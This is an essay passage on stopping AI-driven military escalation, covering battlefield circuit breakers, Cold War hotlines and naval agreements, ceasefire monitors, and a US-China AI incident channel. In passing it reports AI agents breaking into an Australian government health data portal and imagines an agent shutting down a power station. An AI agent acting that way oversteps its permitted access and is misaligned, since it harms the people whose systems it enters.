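The story extends the argument from fast weapons to opaque plans. Its leaders can't check the advice they get, but they follow it because the systems have been right before and there is no time to ask questions. The story doesn't show how likely such a war is, because its authors chose the ending. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, see a similar risk in current AI, which could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

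### Circuit breakers for the battlefield

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, contains the most detailed of these proposals for a military circuit breaker. It suggests an *escalation metric* based on changes in factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a breaker linked to this metric. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers on all sides would pause or reduce offensive action. Surveillance systems would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

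The proposal acknowledges that a battlefield has no central authority like an exchange, and that an aggressor might stay below the threshold that triggers a pause. Suppose a country seizes a small island in one morning with 2,000 soldiers, on one front and with few types of weapon. The metric barely moves. When the defender sends ships, aircraft and 20,000 soldiers to retake the island, the circuit breaker trips, and the pause leaves the aggressor in control of it. The proposal would let defenders respond in proportion, but the two sides would rarely agree on what was proportionate.

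The writers accept the risk that defenders may suffer short-term defeats in order to avoid a larger war, but a government that expects to be the defender may not accept that risk.

Compliance would also be hard to verify. The writers cite the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors can look for physical evidence such as chemicals and factories. A country could show inspectors a program with a working breaker and then use a copy without one. It would have a strong reason to cheat, because its forces could keep advancing while the other side's systems were paused.

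Exchanges cancelled many trades after the flash crash. No one could cancel the results of a war in the same way, because deaths are permanent, even if a treaty returns captured land.

A powerful outsider can sometimes do part of an exchange's job. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Investors were selling the pound, and the United States refused to support emergency loans for Britain until Britain backed down. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, and British and French troops had left by Christmas. In March 1957 Israel gave up the territory it had taken. The American pressure worked because Britain urgently needed the money. No outside country has similar leverage over the United States or China.

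### Hotlines, rules at sea and ceasefire monitors

Most of the existing substitutes help countries that already want to avoid a war. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes several from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the 1967 and 1973 Arab-Israeli wars to prevent misunderstandings. A hotline can give a leader a reason to wait, but the leader is still free to go ahead.

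The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a narrower problem. American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, and a collision or a mock attack might have led to shooting. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. It resembles a limit on trading orders more than a circuit breaker, since it was meant to prevent the dangerous event. Captains could follow it without waiting for instructions from their capitals, which makes it a promising model for automated ships and aircraft. Each side could also see whether the other was complying, which is much harder with software.

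Agreements like these depend on each country continuing to consent. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

An exchange can suspend trading without a trader's permission, but ceasefire monitors, though independent of both sides, usually have little power over them. International observers recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, but could only report them. A UN force had stood between Egypt and Israel since the Suez crisis, but Egypt told it to leave in May 1967. The UN complied, and war broke out on 5 June.

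### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents the channel would cover or what information the two sides would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. The arrangement also has no means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks.

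In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an incident might be, for example, an AI agent breaking into websites in the US or China, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

If the threshold is so low that each country reports every suspicious login, the other will soon ignore the messages, but if countries report only disasters, the warning may arrive after the other side has retaliated.

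Governments may not know about an incident in time. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 and which now exchange messages around the clock. Those centres report on what governments do with their own weapons, but the most advanced AI belongs to private companies, and some recent break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. Triolo likewise thinks both countries first need rules that make their companies report serious incidents at home.

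A suspicious government may not believe even a prompt message. If an AI agent shuts down a Chinese power station, the United States will say it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. The message is more convincing if it includes details China can check, such as the addresses of the computers involved and when the company will disconnect them. If the attack stops then, China has evidence that the United States is trying to end it, though not that it was an accident.

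With such information, the channel could give both sides a reason to pause after an accident. It could not interrupt an exchange that doubles in seconds, because people would have to write, read and discuss the messages. It would help even less in a war that one side had started deliberately.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither report explains how one country could check whether the other complied. The rule Bessent described would also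 have allowed every attack in Price and colleagues' fictional war, because human leaders approved them all.
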